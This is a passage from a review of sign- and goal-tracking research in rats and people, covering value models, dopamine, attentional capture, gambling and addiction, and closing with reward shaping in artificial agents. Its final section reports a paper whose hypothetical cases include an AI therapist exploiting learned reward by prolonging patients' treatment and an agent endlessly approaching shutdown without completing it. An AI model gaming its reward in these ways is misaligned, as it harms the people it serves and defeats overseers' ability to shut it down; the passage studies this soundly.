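They also found that Lesaint and colleagues' prediction about the pellet, which Lee and colleagues had apparently confirmed, followed from the idea behind the model but not from its original equations. In those equations, a rat that had been at the lever compared the pellet's arrival with the lever's value, not the cup's. When it ate, it compared the reward with the value of food, which left no error.

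Cinotti and colleagues corrected this by having the simulated rat lower the cup's value when it finds the cup empty and raise it when it eats there, even on trials when it first visited the lever. With this change, the simulated response to the pellet was larger after long waits. The correction makes good sense, since the pellet does come from the cup, but it was meant to reproduce a result the experimenters already had.

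The new simulations used twenty artificial rats with different values of ω, each given both a short and a long wait. The cup's loss of value per wait was set at 0.01 for the short wait and 0.1 for the long one. Cinotti and colleagues chose these figures by hand because they lacked data detailed enough to fit them, so the simulations show the direction of an effect, but its size means little. On a scale from −1 for the cup to 1 for the lever, the simulated groups averaged below −0.7 and above 0.5, a far wider gap than between the real groups.

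They also ran each learning system alone. Changing the wait had a strong effect when only object values guided the rat and almost none when only the model-based system did. The model therefore predicts that a short enough wait could make every rat in a colony goal-track, including those with a high ω, whom Cinotti and colleagues call latent sign-trackers. But no wait, however long, should turn a strongly model-based rat into a sign-tracker. Lee and colleagues' long-wait group still contained a few goal-trackers, though goal-tracking in that group declined over training.

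The mismatch in timing was clearer when the simulated rats could make a second choice during each lever presentation. They tended to go to the lever first and the cup later, which makes sense for an animal about to eat from the cup, whereas the real short-wait rats tended to go to the cup first and the lever later.

Cinotti and colleagues suggest that uncertainty explains the reversal. In their short-wait simulations, the cup had the higher value, but the lever's value was still rising after many trials. A rat might therefore visit the cup first and then investigate the lever because it was still uncertain of the lever's value. This is plausible, but the model has no term for uncertainty, so the simulations illustrate the explanation without testing it. The model does imply that goal-tracking should fade with long training as the lever's value catches up. Lee and colleagues' short-wait rats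 moved in that direction within 250 trials, while the simulated rats went increasingly to the cup over 500, so the model may correctly predict the eventual shift but not how quickly it happens.

### Is it the empty cup or the wait?

Besides changing the number of empty visits, a longer wait may have helped the long-wait rats learn more per trial, because animals often learn faster when rewards are further apart relative to the delay between cue and reward. Lee and colleagues doubt this because the short-wait rats visited the cup more while the lever was present from early on, which suggests that they learned the relation between lever and reward just as quickly. But the groups' learning speeds are hard to compare, as they are for the two bred lines of rats.

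More recent work makes the timing explanation harder to dismiss. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, attribute the speed of both kinds of learning to the time between rewards. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice with their heads held still ran along a virtual hallway for sugar, with a blank screen between runs. The start of the hallway triggered more dopamine release when the waits between runs were long. The mice could not visit a food cup during these waits, so the empty visits that rats make are unlikely to explain the effect. A fall in the value of the surroundings could explain it, so the finding is compatible with part of Lesaint and colleagues' model. The finding does not bear on the response to the pellet, where the cup matters most.

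In *Learning what to approach*, Eshel and Steinberg (2018) proposed a more direct test, also suggested earlier by Lesaint and colleagues, in which the cup is removed between trials. If the rats' visits to the empty cup cause the difference, the length of the wait should then stop affecting whether they sign-track. If long waits make every cue more noticeable, the difference should remain. Eshel and Steinberg also recommended giving the same rat both waits in turn to see whether it switches between lever and cup.

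Neither of Lee and colleagues' groups matched the dopamine patterns that Flagel and colleagues had found. The long-wait rats mostly sign-tracked, but their dopamine response to the pellet did not decline. The short-wait rats often visited the cup, but their response to the pellet disappeared. This response is therefore not a simple marker of whether a rat is a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. A model that assigns values to objects can account for these results, because in such a model the response depends on how the cup's value has changed, not on a fixed type of rat.

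### How an intermediate object comes to outrank the next step

In these models, a value near 1 for the lever is correct, because food always follows the lever. The cup's value is too low at the moment of choice, because a single number has to cover the cup both when food is on its way and when it isn't. The lever is therefore overvalued relative to the cup, even though the rat will eat at the cup.

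The same thing can happen with any object that is present only when a reward is coming. A learner has few occasions to lower that object's value, while something that is always there, like the cup, loses value on each visit that brings no reward. If the learner then uses stored values to decide what to approach, it will prefer the object whose value was rarely lowered. More experience of the same kind doesn't change this preference. In the worked example, the cup's value stays near 0.17 after a thousand trials as long as the rat keeps making three empty visits per wait.

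A separate value for "cup while the lever is out" would fix this problem, but storing a value for each situation takes more memory and slows learning. A rat that learned about a new food source in one situation would have to learn about it again in every other, instead of applying a single object value to all of them at once. Storing values by object is therefore reasonable in most settings, although it misleads the learner in autoshaping.

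### Explanations without a planner

Other models produce both sign-trackers and goal-trackers without separating model-based from model-free learning. Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, assume that a cue comes to evoke a memory of the reward. The rat then learns reward predictions from both the cue and the memory, using the prediction-error formula for each. The total prediction has a sign component and a goal component, so two rats could expect the same amount of food but differ in how much each component contributes.

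The HeiDI model explains differences between rats by how strongly each rat perceives the cue and the food. *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses* gives each rat a fixed sensitivity to the cue and another to the food, so the same training produces different behaviour in different rats. According to *Prediction error in models of adaptive behavior*, a rat in the model learns an association from lever to food and one from food to lever. The perceived intensity of the food limits the strength of the lever-to-food association, and the perceived intensity of the lever limits the strength of the food-to-lever association. When the lever appears, the rat's behaviour depends on how intense the lever is compared with the memory of food.

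HeiDI improves on Lesaint and colleagues' model by dealing with timing within a trial. It assumes that the lever seems less intense the longer it has been out, so the balance between lever and food can change over the eight seconds. Its account of individual differences could also be tested by using a more conspicuous lever or a stronger-tasting pellet, which should shift rats along the scale even if the wait between trials stays the same.

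Lee and colleagues point out that the rival models of the time had not predicted that the wait would matter. This supports object values, but the support would be stronger if the cup-removal experiment had ruled out the other effects of waiting. No single experiment yet distinguishes between all of these models, because each explains why some rats go to the lever and others to the cup.

### How far "model-free" describes a sign-tracker

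Researchers often summarise this work by calling sign-trackers model-free and goal-trackers model-based. In *Reward-mediated, model-free reinforcement-learning mechanisms in Pavlovian and instrumental tasks are related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) tested whether this description holds outside the lever procedure. They gave 20 male rats five days of lever training and then taught them a task with two choices per trial. A rat first pressed one of two levers, which lit a pair of holes, and then poked one of the lit holes, which sometimes earned it sweetened milk. In the final version, each lever lit its own pair of holes on most trials and the other lever's pair on 30 per cent.

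Those rare trials separate the two kinds of learning. Suppose the rat presses the left lever, the holes usually lit by the right lever light up instead, and the rat gets milk. A model-free rat presses the left lever again because reward followed it, whereas a model-based rat switches to the right lever because it is more likely to light those holes again.

Rats that sign-tracked more also relied more on model-free learning in this task, particularly by repeating choices that had earned milk. But sign-tracking was not related to how much they used model-based learning, so sign-trackers may be more strongly driven by past reward without being any worse at planning.

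Moin Afshar and colleagues also fitted a version of Lesaint and colleagues' model to the individual rats' lever training. The model using object values alone described most of them better than the full version with five adjustable settings, while the model-based system alone did best for the rats with the strongest goal-tracking. Few of the rats were goal-trackers, so this was a poor sample for judging the model-based half. Each rat also supplied only 125 trials, too few to pin down five settings, and the experimenters ended up fixing four of them at typical values. (In their notation, ω is the weight of the model-based system, the reverse of its meaning here.)

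A visit to the cup doesn't prove that a rat is planning. A latent sign-tracker may go there because a short wait has left the cup with a high object value. Adolescent rats also make it harder to equate goal-tracking with planning. Many researchers think that model-based learning matures late, yet the adolescents' extra goal-tracking in *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* declined when the food lost its value. That paper notes that most work on late maturation comes from humans and from tasks in which actions earn rewards, so the two findings may not conflict.

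Sign-tracking declined in some of the devaluation experiments, which seems to conflict with calling it model-free. Cinotti and colleagues reply that a model-free learner can still respond to devaluation because it keeps learning from outcomes, and that it might adjust quickly in a procedure as simple as autoshaping. This explanation holds if the rat encounters the lever again and then gets the devalued food. It doesn't explain an immediate difference between devalued and control groups in a test without food, because both groups have the same new experience of the lever.

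The salt experiment is even harder to reconcile with the label, and Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no mechanism for such instant changes in a cue's appeal.

The term "model-free" also leaves out the main reason Lesaint and colleagues' simulated rats go to the lever, which is that they store values by object and update the values of some objects more often than others. An ordinary model-free learner goes to the cup. How an animal computes value is separate from what it attaches value to, since a rat could in principle plan with object values or store values for whole situations. Most experiments on sign-trackers have examined how they compute value, and Lee and colleagues' comparison of waits is one of the few that bears on what they attach it to.

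## Sign-tracking in people, gambling and addiction

People should be good subjects for testing whether sign-trackers rely on stored values and goal-trackers on planning, because they can do more complicated tasks than rats and lie still in a brain scanner. Much of the interest in the rats also comes from addiction in people, who often respond strongly to cues for a drug they have given up. But people rarely show attraction to a cue by gnawing it, as rats do, so researchers have had to look for other signs.

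### From the lever to the screen

In the 1970s and 1980s, a few experimenters gave children and students boxes with lights, levers and coin dispensers. Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024), in *Implementations of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Behavior in Humans*, report that most of these experiments found no clear attraction to the cue. They suspect that adults are hard to test this way because they have learned not to touch what doesn't belong to them.

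Most later studies measure where people look instead. In a typical version, a rectangle at one end of a computer screen marks the place where coins will appear. A patterned shape comes up at the other end for three seconds, and then a coin appears in the rectangle. An eye tracker records where the person looks while the shape is on the screen, which gives a score:

(time on cue − time on reward location) / (time on cue + time on reward location)

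This score is the response bias from the rat index, with seconds of looking in place of lever presses and cup entries. Someone who looks at the cue for 1.8 seconds and at the rectangle for 0.6 seconds scores (1.8 − 0.6) / (1.8 + 0.6) = 0.5.

Schad, Rapp and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating neural learning signals in human sign- and goal-trackers*, used gaze to test how sign- and goal-tracking relate to model-free and model-based learning. In a brain scanner, 129 men saw five cues, each a fractal-like picture with a tone, over 80 trials. Each cue always preceded its own outcome, a picture of money on the other side of the screen, and the outcomes ranged from a €2 loss to a €2 win. The 43 men whose gaze moved most towards the cue as its value rose counted as sign-trackers, and the 43 whose gaze moved most towards the reward's location counted as goal-trackers.

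The scans showed a reward prediction error in the sign-trackers' brains but no detectable one in the goal-trackers'. The goal-trackers had a stronger *state* prediction error, which is surprise at which picture appears, regardless of its value. Pupils widened with the cue's learned value only in the men who were sign-trackers. These findings are good support for the account based on rats, because the scans and pupil measurements were separate from the gaze measure used to define the groups.

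The men's gaze fits the account less well. Schad and colleagues fitted a model with a parameter that is 0 when a cue's stored value alone steers the eyes and 1 when model-based uncertainty alone does. Goal-trackers averaged 0.84 and sign-trackers 0.48, so the sign-trackers seem to have used both. Both groups also spent most of the time looking at the cue. A human "goal-tracker" therefore looks at the reward's location somewhat more than other people do, whereas a goal-tracking rat may ignore the lever almost completely.

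The 2026 scoping review by Heck and colleagues covers 48 studies, few of which compare one measure with another. In one experiment with a real lever, people who looked at the lever more did not reliably press it more. In another, children who touched the lever more also tended to stand near it and turn towards it more. In a third experiment, several reactions to a picture that had preceded a favourite snack were not strongly related to one another. Of the four recent experiments with real levers or buttons, two found a link between sign-tracking and impulsivity and two did not. According to the review, a gaze score that researchers measured again after four months was reliable for sign-tracking but not for goal-tracking.

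### A colour that means money

Nearly half of the 48 studies use a task called value-modulated attentional capture. The screen shows five circles and a diamond, and the person must quickly report whether a line inside the diamond is vertical or horizontal. One circle is coloured, and its colour shows how many points a fast, correct answer will earn. Green might mean 500 points and orange 10. The points are later exchanged for money. The colour does not help people find the diamond, so the best strategy is to ignore it. People nonetheless look at the high-value colour more than at the low-value one, and find the diamond more slowly when the high-value colour is present.

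In 2015 Le Pelley and colleagues ran an experiment in which the computer cancelled the reward for a trial if the person looked at the coloured circle. With the values above, a glance at green would lose 500 points and a glance at orange only 10, so people had more reason to avoid looking at green. They still looked more at the colour that signalled the larger reward.

This is an omission schedule for eye movements, and the result resembles the pigeons' pecking at a key when pecking lost them grain. In other experiments, people kept looking even after the experimenters had told them about the penalty. Later work by Pearson and Le Pelley suggests that the penalty can weaken the pull of the colour, just as losing grain had some effect on the pigeons.

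Other findings support calling this sign-tracking. The colour keeps attracting attention after the reward has lost its value, which parallels some devaluation results in rats. In brain imaging, people who released more dopamine in the dorsal striatum were more distracted by the high-value colour.

But unlike in autoshaping, the reward in this task depends on a fast, correct answer, so the learning isn't purely Pavlovian. There is also no separate place where the reward arrives. Someone who ignores the green circle might be a goal-tracker or just good at concentrating.

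Looking at something also doesn't show that a person is drawn to it. After Saunders and Robinson blocked their dopamine, the rats still turned towards the lever but approached it much less. If people are like those rats, they could keep glancing at a colour that had lost most of its motivational pull. The capture experiments show convincingly that past reward can direct attention against a person's interests. Showing that people want the colour would require something like the nose-poke test, in which they could work to see it again.

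### Slow to revise a cue's value

In *Reduced Pavlovian value updating alters decision-making in sign-trackers*, Degni, Mattioni and colleagues (2026) asked how a cue can lead people into worse choices. Sixty volunteers who had not eaten for three hours learned that one picture usually preceded a favourite snack, a second usually preceded a different snack, and a third preceded no snack.

Participants then chose between two levers drawn on a screen. The rich lever delivered the first snack with a probability of 70 per cent, and the poor lever delivered the second snack with a probability of 30 per cent. If the lever they did not choose would have delivered a snack, that snack stayed available until they next chose that lever. Trying the poor lever was therefore worthwhile on about 30 per cent of trials, but not more. In the last phase, the pictures appeared above the levers, although they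 now had no bearing on which lever would deliver a snack.

When the picture for the second snack appeared, both groups at first chose the poor lever too often. Goal-trackers soon corrected this, but sign-trackers showed no clear improvement over 30 trials.

Degni and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices to test whether sign-trackers gave the picture more weight or were slower to revise its value. They found a lower learning rate for cues in sign-trackers but no difference in weight. The data favoured slow revision over extra weight by a factor of about 95, and over a combination of the two by a factor of about 8. In the fitted model, the misleading picture stopped favouring the second snack after about ten presentations in sign-trackers and about five in goal-trackers.

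This fits the suggestion that sign-tracking rats persist after the food has stopped because they update the lever's value slowly. Attraction to the pictures may also differ, since only the sign-trackers' pupils widened more for the food pictures than for the worthless one.

The groups were less distinct than their names suggest. Degni and colleagues classed the half of the volunteers with the higher gaze scores as sign-trackers and the other half as goal-trackers. The goal-trackers averaged 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which still favours the cue. The sign-trackers scored only 0.02 higher for the food pictures than for the worthless picture, so food had done little to increase their looking. The difference between the groups came mostly from goal-trackers, who looked more towards the snack's location when a snack was coming.

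Women may sign-track more than men by this measure. *Toward a Translational Model of Sex‐Associated Pavlovian Phenotypes* (Degni and Garofalo, 2025) pooled data from 232 people, 119 of them women, and reports a difference much like the one in rats, where females also sign-track more than males.

### Sign-trackers and pictures of alcohol

If sign-tracking reflects a general attraction to reward cues, sign-trackers who drink should also be drawn to pictures of alcohol. Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* with 159 young adults who drank at least occasionally. The participants did the gaze task with virtual coins. They then looked freely at 60 pairs of pictures, each pair shown for 2.5 seconds, with alcohol in one picture and a similar neutral scene in the other.

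| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of first looks that went to alcohol | Small difference among groups (P = 0.02). Sign-trackers scored higher than intermediates (P = 0.03) but not reliably higher than goal-trackers (P = 0.10) |
| Share of looking time spent on alcohol | No reliable difference (P = 0.37) |
| Alcohol consumption | No reliable difference (P = 0.11) |
| Correlation of the gaze score with drinking or impulsivity | None reliable |

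Group membership accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in first looks, and first looks were unrelated to how much people drank. Time spent looking at alcohol was related to drinking, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.26, but sign-trackers did not differ from the others in how long they looked. The study therefore gives little reason to think that sign-tracking contributes to drinking through attention.

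The 2026 study could have missed a modest effect, because only 14 per cent of its participants, or about 22 people, were sign-trackers. An earlier study from the same laboratory, with nearly the same task, had found that sign-trackers drank more than goal-trackers. Participants in that study could win a €20 voucher. Those in the 2026 study earned only points and badges, so a cue for a worthless coin may have acquired little value.

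### Cues that pay unreliably

Rats typically approach and handle a lever more when it brings food only half the time than when it always does, and more of them become sign-trackers. This happens even though the unreliable lever should be less attractive, since its stored value settles around 0.5 if a pellet is worth 1. Irregular waits between trials have a similar effect. Heck and colleagues' review of uncertainty also describes rats that began training with highly unpredictable rewards and went on responding more vigorously after the rewards became more predictable.

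When animals can choose, they almost never prefer an uncertain reward to a certain one, so enjoyment of gambling is probably not the explanation.

Uncertain rewards also draw people's attention. In one version of the capture task, one colour signals either 500 or 10 points, with equal probability. People's eyes are drawn to it more than to colours with a predictable reward. This happens even on the first eye movement, and when people know that the colour doesn't predict which reward they will get.

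In *The effects of reward uncertainty and alcohol intoxication on human sign- and goal-tracking*, Heck, Anselme, Quertemont and colleagues (2026) gave the gaze task to 118 people. The cue preceded a coin on every trial for some participants and on half the trials for others. About half of each group had drunk rum and cola, and the rest had drunk something without alcohol.

In the first 20 trials, people with the unreliable cue had higher sign-tracking scores (P = 0.03). In the next 20, the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.18). Alcohol had no significant effect on the scores in either block. Because looking less at the place where coins appear raises the score, people with the unreliable cue may have scored higher at first simply because coins appeared there half as often, giving them less reason to watch it.

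The coins then stopped for 15 trials. Participants who were used to a reliable cue looked at it more than before, although the experimenters had expected them to lose interest in it soonest. Those used to an unreliable cue showed no clear change from the earlier blocks. The participants may have been trying to work out what had gone wrong.

That behaviour fits one of the main explanations for the effect of uncertainty: animals attend to a cue while they still have something to learn about it. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed a rule of this kind in 1980. An unreliable cue holds an animal's attention because what follows it continues to be surprising, which is no longer true once a cue is reliable. For an animal looking for food in the wild, investigating an ambiguous sign may well be worth the effort.

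Because of the surprises, dopamine neurons also keep receiving prediction errors. With a stored value of 0.5, the error is +0.5 each time food arrives and −0.5 each time it doesn't. This explains why dopamine activity continues at the time of the reward, but not why the lever becomes more attractive, since the errors cancel out and leave the lever's value at 0.5.

Patrick Anselme has proposed that uncertainty acts more as a challenge than as a reward. On his account, an unreliable cue activates stress systems that mobilise effort, and stress hormones then increase dopamine activity. This would explain how animals can respond vigorously to something they would not choose. Heck and colleagues think stress may account for the immediate effects of uncertainty, and sensitised dopamine systems for the lasting ones.

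Attention and motivation may also respond differently to uncertainty. In one human experiment, people looked longest at cues of intermediate reliability, but reliable cues increased their actions most. The capture results may therefore have a different cause from the rats' vigorous lever pressing, although both follow from unreliable rewards.

### From the unreliable lever to the casino

Gambling combines unpredictable rewards with conspicuous cues. Slot machines flash and play sounds before and during a payout, so these cues could become attractive in the same way as a lever that only sometimes predicts a reward. Some researchers also suggest that long exposure to unpredictable rewards sensitises the dopamine system much as a drug might.

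The rat experiments support the part of this argument that concerns cues. They are weaker evidence about why people keep betting, because a rat in an autoshaping chamber stakes nothing and cannot lose. In a human study by Cherkasova and colleagues, reward-paired cues encouraged risky choices more in goal-trackers than in sign-trackers, the opposite of what one would expect if attraction to the cue drove the risk-taking.

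### How drug use may change "wanting"

In their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction, published in 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems behind "wanting" over-reactive to drugs and drug cues, and that this change can last for years. "Liking" need not increase, so a person may want a drug more without enjoying it more, and may even enjoy it less. In the κ formula described earlier, sensitisation means that κ stays high for drug cues.

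The theory, unlike withdrawal, explains why people often relapse months or years after their physical withdrawal symptoms have ended, sometimes after meeting a familiar cue. A sensitised dopamine system does not return to normal when drug use stops, whereas hunger fades once an animal has eaten.

Redish (2004) proposed a different mechanism, based on prediction errors. A drug that directly raises dopamine produces a positive error that learning cannot cancel. If each dose produces an error of at least 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the value of the drug's cue grows by at least 0.1 every time, without limit.

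Heck and colleagues suggest that reward uncertainty could act similarly because it, too, keeps prediction errors going. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Under uncertainty, negative errors balance the positive ones. Newer models therefore assume that people learn more from gains than from losses, but this isn't enough by itself. Suppose a gambler has a learning rate of 0.2 for wins and 0.1 for losses, and wins half the time. The cue's value V stops changing when

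0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V

so V settles at about 0.67. That is above 0.5 but still below the value of a cue that always pays. If unreliable cues really are more compelling, something other than these errors must add to their pull, such as sensitisation, effort or attention.

Repeated drug exposure also increases goal-trackers' reactions to drug cues, so a person or rat need not start out as a sign-tracker to become sensitised. After rats have had intermittent access to cocaine, the behavioural differences between sign-trackers and goal-trackers largely disappear.

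### Which rats relapse, and to what

Many experiments have found that sign-tracking rats take more of a drug, are more likely to choose it over food, and return to seeking it more readily when they meet a cue that used to accompany it. *When cues take the wheel*, a 2026 review, reports that sign-trackers also drank more alcohol by choice and worked harder for its cues.

Most of this evidence concerns cues that accompany the drug, such as a light that comes on as it enters the rat's body. Goal-trackers respond more than sign-trackers to the surroundings in which they took the drug, and they relapse more to a signal that the drug is *available*. For a smoker, the flick of a lighter is like the first kind of cue, and an "open" sign at the tobacconist's is like the signal of availability. A rat's type may therefore be a better predictor of which cues will tempt it than of whether it will relapse.

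One study found no link between sign-tracking and addiction-like behavior (*Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior following prolonged cocaine self-administration*). The length of drug use may matter, since sign-trackers and goal-trackers become more alike with some patterns of cocaine exposure.

### Does sign-tracking make people vulnerable?

Schad and Huys predicted in *Pavlovian sign- and goal-tracking in humans reflects model-free and model-based learning* (2020) that goal-trackers should have a lower risk of addiction, because drugs act through dopamine and goal-trackers don't depend on it for this kind of learning. Schad's team later studied people with alcohol dependence who had recently stopped drinking. These patients sign-tracked no more than healthy people did and, contrary to the prediction, the goal-trackers among them relapsed more.

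Studies of attentional capture suggest the opposite. Among people seeking treatment for alcohol problems, Watson and colleagues found that those who were more distracted by the high-value colour had more severe problems and were more likely to have relapsed three months later. Albertella and colleagues found that people distracted in this way were also more likely to fail to complete a month without alcohol.

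The conflict may come from the methods. The capture task requires people to resist a distraction, so it measures self-control as well as attraction, and either could affect relapse. In a study of students, capture was linked to illicit drug use only in those with weak control over their attention. The gaze task doesn't require this restraint. One study using it linked sign-tracking to heavier drinking, but several others found no link with substance use. In a different test, where people pressed a button to keep pictures on the screen, healthy people sign-tracked more than drug users.

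Human data support a link between distraction by reward cues and alcohol problems, and distraction has predicted relapse in people who were trying to stop. The data don't yet support the stronger claim that sign-tracking is a stable trait that makes people prone to addiction. Most studies measured cue attraction in people who already drank or used drugs, and incentive sensitisation theory predicts that drug use itself increases that attraction. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to test people before they start drinking or using drugs and follow them for years, using a measure that gives consistent results when repeated.

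## How an intermediate state could gain pull in an artificial agent

The formula that moves value from the pellet to the lever also trains artificial agents, programs that choose actions and adjust themselves according to a number called the reward. Such an agent passes through many intermediate states before it earns any reward. For example, it may have to find a key, open a door or run a test on some code. If food can make a lever attractive to a rat, reward might make one of these states attractive to the agent. But an agent can seek an intermediate state for different reasons, which people who discuss the problem often confuse.

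### Payment, estimate and disposition

Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward by carrying parcels through a gate to a loading bay, and after training it reliably heads for the gate. Its designers may also have rewarded it for reaching the gate, to speed up its learning. In that case, reaching the gate is a proxy built into the reward function, and a robot that lingers there is doing what it was rewarded for.

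If the designers rewarded only deliveries, the robot may have learned that the gate leads to the bay. Its estimate of the gate's value is then high only because the gate predicts deliveries. Or training may have left the robot disposed to go to the gate whether or not the gate still leads to reward.

The designers could tell these cases apart by moving the loading bay to the near side of the gate. A robot that is rewarded at the gate will keep going there as long as the reward continues. A robot guided by an estimate should stop once it has learned about the move. A robot that still goes to the gate after ample chance to learn, and without being rewarded there, has a disposition towards the gate. Such tests have the same weakness as extinction in rats, because an agent that corrects its estimates slowly will look for a while like one that seeks the gate regardless. If an agent has stopped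 learning, its outdated estimate will never be corrected and so works just like a fixed disposition.

*Two notions of a goal* calls the output of the reward function an agent's success metric, and the states that its learned behaviour leads it to pursue its target states. Rewarding the agent for reaching the gate changes the success metric. But the agent can come to pursue the gate as a target state even when the success metric is exactly what the designers intended.

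### When a high value adds no pull of its own

An example task has a neutral state n, a cue state c and a goal. From n the agent can move to c. From c it can return to n or move to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, V(c) is 1 and V(n) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

At c, going on is worth 1 and going back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so an agent that acts on these values goes on. The high value of c leads the agent from n to c but gives it no reason to stay there or return.

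Now suppose the designers notice how valuable c is and pay the agent 1 each time it enters, as though value were reward. An agent that shuttles between n and c for ever collects

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An agent that enters c once and goes on to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It would collect more by shuttling in and out of c, so the best behaviour is now never to reach the goal. Any reward for entering c above about 0.21 has the same effect. With γ at 0.99, the threshold drops to about 0.02, because a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly counts for more when it discounts the future less.

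Extra reward that guides learning is called shaping, and there is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that designers can add a bonus for each move without changing which behaviour is best, provided the bonus has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (phi), called a potential, is any fixed score for states, s is the state the agent leaves, and s′ is the state it enters. If the designers use V as the potential and give the finished episode a value of 0, the three moves give the following rewards.

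| Rule | n to c | c to goal | c back to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra 1 for entering c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original reward plus γV(s′) − V(s) | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

In the last row, the direct path earns 0 in total, and each detour back to n lowers that total by 0.19. The loss was the same in the original task, where going back from c lowered the agent's expected return from 1 to 0.81.

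In an episode that ends, the agent's first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and its second adds γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]. The two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every course of action therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If the episode never ends, the latest Φ term has no later term to cancel it, but discounting shrinks it towards zero.

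The potential doesn't have to be accurate. If the designers wrongly score c at 5, entering it brings a bonus of 3.6, but leaving it for n brings a penalty of 4.19. Going round the loop still gives a slight net loss, and going straight to the goal still comes to 0. The agent is protected because it loses on leaving whatever it gained on arriving. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus of another form changes the best behaviour in some environment. They traced well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses, one of which had taught a simulated cyclist to ride in circles.

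When V is the potential, the reward plus the bonus is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward prediction error from the rats' learning rule. If an agent received these errors in place of the original reward, with V held fixed, its best behaviour would be the same as before. So a cue can train an animal or a program by raising its expectations without rewarding it for staying near the cue. When a rat pokes a hole to bring out the lever, its expectation of food rises, then falls when the lever retracts and no pellet comes. If the rat learned fully from both changes, it would have no lasting reason to poke.

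### When a slight confusion of means and ends does great harm

Few designers would deliberately reward a robot with the full value of every intermediate state, but they may do something similar by accident when they learn the reward from people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant should cook them more often in the first case, but look for healthier ice cream in the second.

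They define conflation as a learned reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V of being in each state:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The degree of conflation, β, ranges from just above 0 to 1. When β is 1, the learned reward consists entirely of value. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Because the task has no end and the agent aims for the highest average reward per step, V here measures how much better or worse than average the agent's prospects are from each state.

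In one example, a common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental goal gives −1 and a terminal goal gives a large reward M. When the agent tries to leave the common state, it succeeds only with probability ε (epsilon) at each step, and then arrives at the instrumental goal. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns a true reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. With 3 per cent conflation, the learned reward for the instrumental goal rises from −1 to about 1.9. Staying there earns that learned reward on every step, while completing cycles earns about 1.0 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any behaviour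 can produce.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens at any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, once M is large enough and ε small enough. An ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient. At 10 per cent conflation, that means an ε below 0.033 and an M above 900. These bounds are conservative, and by their formulas much less extreme environments can also trap the agent. With M fixed at 100, the conflation needed to trap it depends heavily on how hard it is to return to the terminal goal.

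| Chance of leaving the common state at each step | Average steps spent there per cycle | Conflation needed to trap the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2% |

The danger thus depends on the environment at least as much as on the error in the reward. Mixing even a little value into the reward does great harm when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily stay in, or return to, a state with high value but little reward. When the agent can quickly reach the real goal again, mixing in a good deal of value hardly matters.

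In a common method, introduced by Paul Christiano and others in 2017, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that gives the preferred clips higher totals. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within a clip, but they may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge in this way, and each clip shows a single move from the same starting state, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

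Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist an urge for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward learned from expert judgments of transcripts is likely to favour these early successes. But a cured patient stops coming, so the program could collect more reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely. In another hypothetical case, an owner wants to shut an agent down. If the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown, the agent does best by taking such steps for ever without switching off. They also discuss an actual game-playing agent that stayed at the top of a ladder.

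The proof covers only the three-state environment, and the paper acknowledges that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Its other cases therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not follow from the theorem. The mechanism still needs no unusual assumptions about the agent, which acts exactly as its reward function specifies.

The shaping theorem suggests rewarding changes in value instead of its level as a remedy. Work by Bradley Knox and others, which Marklund and colleagues review, studied something close to this, using each action's advantage relative to the best one available as the reward. An exact advantage function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but the agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The n–c task shows how this can happen. The correct advantages are 0 for entering c and −0.19 for going back.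 If the learned function mistakenly gives 0.3 for entering c, shuttling earns about 0.68 and going to the goal only 0.3. The error isn't a difference of potentials, so leaving c doesn't cancel it.

### How good a guide the animals are

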